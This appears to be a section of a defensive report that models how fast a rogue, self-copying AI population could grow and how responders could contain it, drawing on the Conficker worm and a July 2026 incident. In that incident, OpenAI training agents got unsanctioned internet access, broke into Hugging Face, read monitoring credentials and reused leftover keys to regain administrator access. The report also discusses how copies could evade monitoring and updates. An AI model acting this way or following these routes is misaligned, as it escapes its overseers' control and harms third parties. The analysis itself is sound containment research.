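To turn a doubling time *T* into a deadline, responders need to know *N*₀, the number of copies when somebody detects the population, and *N*\*, the number at which they can no longer shrink it. Growing from *N*₀ to *N*\* takes log₂(*N*\*/*N*₀) doublings, so the containment window lasts *T* times that number. Responders spend the start of the window working out what they are facing, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. If this takes a time *A*, they are left with

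usable window = *T* × log₂(*N*\*/*N*₀) − *A*.

If the result is negative, the population passes *N*\* before the response takes effect.

Growth from 10 to 10,000 copies is just under ten doublings. With three of the doubling times calculated earlier, and before subtracting *A*, it takes:

| Doubling time | How the population grows | Time from 10 to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | Break-ins at Opus 4.6's success rate, with a ready list of targets | 9 hours |
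| 57 hours | The same, with 48 hours of searching per host | 24 days |
| 21 days | Renting a month in advance, with income at twice the rent | 7 months |

### How many copies responders can handle

A population of *N* copies adds *N* × ln 2 / *T* copies a day, with *T* in days. If responders can remove at most *R* copies a day, growth and removal balance at

*N*\* = *R* × *T* / ln 2.

A slow doubling time therefore helps responders twice, because *N*\* is higher and the population takes longer to reach it. These are the windows for a population detected at 10 copies:

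| Doubling time | *N*\* at 100 removals a day | Window | *N*\* at 1,000 removals a day | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | 5 | already closed | 53 | 2 hours |
| 57 hours | 340 | 12 days | 3,400 | 20 days |
| 21 days | 3,000 | 5.7 months | 30,000 | 8 months |

The 9 hours in the first table was a generous estimate of the time available for containment. Just to hold the number of copies at 10,000, responders would have to remove 188,000 a day if it doubled every 53 minutes, 2,900 a day if it doubled every 57 hours, and 330 a day if it doubled every 21 days.

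A fixed number of removals per day describes a single clean-up team. When thousands of owners and companies act separately, the average life of a copy is easier to work with. Over a life of length *L*, a copy produces on average *L* × ln 2 / *T* others. The population shrinks if this is less than one, so the condition for containment is

*L* < *T* / ln 2.

To contain the three populations, defenders must keep the average copy's running time below 76 minutes, 82 hours and 30 days, respectively. That time starts when the copy begins running, which may be long before anybody finds it.

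Because the condition uses the average, a few long-lived copies can outweigh the quick removal of all the others. If nine copies in ten last a day and the tenth lasts 400 days, the average is about 41 days, and the population that rents by the month keeps growing. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that human intruders kept one backdoor in victims' networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

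Containment that barely meets the condition is also slow. If the average life of a rented copy falls to 15 days, the population halves about every three weeks, so 10,000 copies take nine months to die out.

### Growth before anyone notices

Starting the clock at detection is the easiest mistake to make with these figures. A population that doubles every three weeks seems to give responders seven months, but only if somebody notices it at 10 copies. With *N*\* at 10,000, the window depends on the number at detection:

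| Copies at detection | Doubling every 53 minutes | Every 57 hours | Every 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 hours | 24 days | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 8 days | 10 weeks |
| 9,000 | 8 minutes | 9 hours | 3 days |

Responders can repeat the mistake after detection by counting only the copies they have found. If they know of 10 copies but 1,000 exist, and the number doubles every 57 hours, they will think they have 24 days when they have 8.

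It is safer to measure the time available for containment from the first copy. Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes 12 hours, 32 days or 9 months, depending on which of the three doubling times applies, and any delay in detection leaves less of that time for containment.

In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from break-in to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay on edge devices, such as routers, that usually lack monitoring. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities and are perhaps the closest human equivalent of a rogue AI that earns its living online.

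A population that starts with one copy and doubles every 57 hours reaches about 60 copies in 14 days, which leaves 18 of the 32 days. It would run out of hosts long before day 122, when a population that doubles every 21 days would have only 56 copies.

As the population grows, though, so does the number of victims who might notice. If each break-in has a constant daily chance of discovery, with a median time to discovery of 14 days, a population that doubles every 57 hours has an even chance of being noticed by at least one victim within five and a half days, when there are about five copies. A population that doubles every 53 minutes reaches the same odds in seven hours, when there are already about 260 copies.

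But that victim has discovered only one break-in and may clean the machine without suspecting others. Only 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's 2025 cases first found the evidence themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. Most were presumably minor, but someone would have to distinguish the first signs of a rogue population from them.

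Slow growth can leave responders with less time than fast growth if the population is larger when it is exposed. The comparison of routes assumed that one break-in in 100 exposes the whole population, compared with one rental in 10,000. At those invented rates, the chance of exposure reaches one half at about 69 hacked hosts or 6,900 rented ones. If the hacked population doubles every 57 hours, responders who can remove 100 copies a day would then have five and a half days to stop it. The slower-growing rented population would have passed *N*\* more than three weeks before its chance of exposure reached one half.

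### When growth stops before *N*\*

If a population's ceiling is below *N*\*, responders can contain it however late they start. Responders who can close 1,000 rented copies a day have an *N*\* of about 30,000 against the population that doubles every 21 days. If that population's income can pay for only 11,400 copies, responders can start late and still contain it, but they will have more copies to remove, and the copies will have had longer to do damage.

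A shortage of hosts helps responders even before the population reaches its ceiling. Under the standard worm equation, a population with *K* usable hosts and a doubling time of *T* days never adds more than *K* × ln 2 / (4*T*) copies a day. For Qwen3.6-27B, with the assumed 10,000 hosts and a doubling time of 13 hours, that maximum is about 3,200 copies a day. Responders who can remove more than that each day can start at any time and still shrink the population.

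Halving that capacity reduces its effect by much more than half. If responders start late and remove 1,600 copies a day, the population settles at about 8,500, only 15% below its ceiling.

These calculations assume that cleaned machines stay vulnerable. If owners also fix the weakness, *K* falls with every machine they clean, and even a small team eventually removes every copy. A team that repairs 100 machines a day could not keep up with a population that doubles every 53 minutes, but it would still finish in 23 days if there were only 2,300 usable hosts, its repairs held, and the copies found no new hosts.

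Relying on a low ceiling means assuming that nobody, including the rogue AI, finds another way into machines that can run the model. The copies might well find one. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit the average flaw about seven days before its patch comes out.

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of responders dealing with autonomous agents. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

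| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run got unintended internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
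| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A further alert prompted a wider investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began containment |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the models involved, finding one last version on 29 July |

OpenAI responded about a day after the alert of 19 July, nine days after the break-in, and more than three weeks after the June alert. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked when someone should have known that the agents had got out, Hindustan Times reports. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not realise what the agents' communication meant.

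Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection almost by accident. Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the sequence on his blog, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

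Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. The models themselves were running on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could end the incident by shutting those systems down. It had the logs and needed nobody's permission, yet it took ten days from the alert to find the last version of the model. Responders would have none of these advantages against a population of AIs spread across other people's machines.

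If a single copy had escaped on 8 July and doubled every 57 hours, there would have been about 25 copies when the alert came on 19 July and about 460 by 29 July. With a doubling time of 21 days, there would have been two by 29 July.

Axios adds that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including sensor credentials for its security-monitoring tool. A rogue AI with such access might be able to interfere with monitoring, which would delay detection.

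### Conficker

The response to Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows PCs from late 2008, is a better guide to containment when the machines belong to many owners. Microsoft had already released a patch, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009.

PCs infected with the Conficker worm checked 250 new web domains for instructions every day. The worm's operators needed to register only one, while defenders had to block them all. At first, a small security firm did much of the blocking at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) dates the first joint plan to a meeting on 3 February 2009 between Microsoft, the FBI, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. That was about ten weeks after researchers detected the worm.

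The operators responded within 17 days with a new version that chose from 50,000 domains a day across 110 top-level domains, such as .com and .de. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order. The defenders still kept control of most of the botnet, but they made two small errors in March that allowed the operators to update some of the infected machines.

Cleaning the PCs went much worse. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) calls it the group's biggest failure. Some members had wanted more emphasis on clean-up from the start, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*, while others doubted that complete clean-up was realistic. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and Asghari and colleagues found that national anti-botnet centres had made no visible difference.

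Estimates of the botnet's peak size vary widely. If it had five million PCs in early 2009 and one million in late 2014, the number halved about every two and a half years, and the average PC stayed infected for about three and a half years. Containing the rogue population that doubles every 57 hours would require keeping the average time a machine stays infected below 82 hours.

This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. After the defenders cut it off, Conficker did little that a PC's owner would notice, and some internet providers may have thought it too harmless to bother with. A model that occupies a whole GPU is harder to overlook, especially on a company's server.

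But the defenders' success against Conficker would be hard to repeat. They neutralised the worm by cutting infected machines off from its operators, whereas an AI copy that carries its own weights can keep running without instructions from anyone. Air and colleagues point out that such an agent can't be contained at any single point, so responders have to disable every copy.

### Time to decide

Responders also have to agree on what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They saw correct attribution as essential because the international response depended on it. In the scenario, the news that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible came about a week after the attack.

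A week is therefore a plausible value for *A*, with OpenAI's one day as a fast case and Conficker's ten weeks as a slow one. For growth from 10 to 10,000 copies, this leaves:

| Time to decide and act | Doubling every 53 minutes | Every 57 hours | Every 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | too late | 23 days | 208 days |
| 1 week | too late | 17 days | 202 days |
| 10 weeks | too late | too late | 139 days |

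A population that doubles every 53 minutes would grow too fast for a committee to contain. Only automatic defences or a shortage of hosts would stop it in time.

### Who can remove copies

| Route | Who can act | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Device owners | Switch off, reinstall and patch the machine | They have to notice, and each controls only a few machines |
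| Compromise | Network operators | Warn customers or disconnect infected machines | They see traffic, not what a machine is running |
| Compromise | Software makers | Send a patch or removal tool to every customer | An intruder can switch off updates, and many cheap devices never get any |
| Payment | Cloud companies | Shut down every server on an account | They have to know which customer it is |
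| Payment | Banks, card companies and token issuers | Freeze the money | Copies keep running until the prepaid period ends |

Network operators can help with containment because they can match an internet address to a customer. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) reports that researchers redirected the Conficker worm's traffic to their own servers, and some internet providers used the resulting records to identify infected computers. This worked because every infected PC contacted predictable domains. Self-contained copies of an AI would not have to do that, so an operator might have to look for heavy scanning or for a home connection that repeatedly uploads a 13.5 GB model file.

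Software makers can reach the most machines at once. Microsoft distributes a removal tool through Windows' automatic updates, but the Conficker worm disabled those updates and blocked popular security websites. A capable rogue AI would probably try the same.

Fewer people have to act to contain an AI that pays for its compute. Ten thousand hacked machines may have thousands of owners, while 10,000 rented GPUs might belong to 20 cloud companies. If 19 of them closed the AI's accounts, 500 copies would remain. At 21 days per doubling, those copies would need three months to grow back to 10,000, which is probably long enough to persuade or compel the last company. Copies in the hidden clusters that METR described would be harder to remove.

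Closing accounts works best when payment companies act at the same time. If the rogue AI keeps its money, it can open new accounts with other providers as soon as it passes their checks.

### Copies that come back

Any clean-up that leaves survivors only buys time. If responders remove a share *s* of the copies once and then stop, the population needs *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) to recover:

| Share removed | Doubling every 53 minutes | Every 57 hours | Every 21 days |
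|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 minutes | 57 hours | 21 days |
| 95% | 4 hours | 10 days | 3 months |
| 99% | 6 hours | 16 days | 4.6 months |

Surviving copies can most easily retake machines that owners clean without fixing the weakness that let a copy in. When copies hold nearly all the usable hosts and search at random, a cleaned machine stays clean for an average of *T* / ln 2, or 76 minutes for the fastest population. Copies that kept a list of earlier hosts could retake them sooner. If copies retake four out of five cleaned machines, responders who clean 1,000 a day permanently remove only 200, and *N*\* falls to a fifth of its value.

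OpenAI's agents twice regained access after a clean-up. After testing resumed, the 5 July measures kept them off the internet for only one day. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in a storage area and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to replace stolen passwords and keys as well as remove the intruder, because otherwise a copy that has never been on the machine can log in.

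Different attackers can also infect the same machine. Asghari and colleagues found Conficker and another botnet, GameoverZeus, on some of the same machines. PCs that other criminals have already infected would be a ready supply of hosts for a rogue AI, if they had enough memory.

### Technical options against a global population

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, and doubts that any of them would work reliably.

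A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would disable, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, and the damage to the power grid could hurt people more than it hurts the AI.

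Shutting down the internet would interrupt both routes, because copies need a connection to break into new machines and to rent them. But no single control turns the internet off. The US government might be able to disable the system that translates website names into addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are American, but a rogue AI could use numerical addresses instead. Cutting cables and closing exchange points would slow traffic without stopping all of it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the population, and people would still have to remove the existing copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

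Vermeer thinks AI tools are more promising, though speculative. One type would spread to vulnerable machines and use up their computing power before the rogue AI could, which would reduce the number of copies it could run. Another would hunt down and delete copies, which would shorten their average life. Defenders could run the hunters on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could take or rent. However, a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control.

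His pessimism applies to the most extreme case. He leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious first steps against a few hundred copies. He concludes that governments and companies should agree on their responses in advance, because coordinated action is more likely to work than anything one country does alone. Such an agreement shortens *A*. If the population doubles every 57 hours, deciding a week sooner gains as much time as raising *N*\* almost eightfold.
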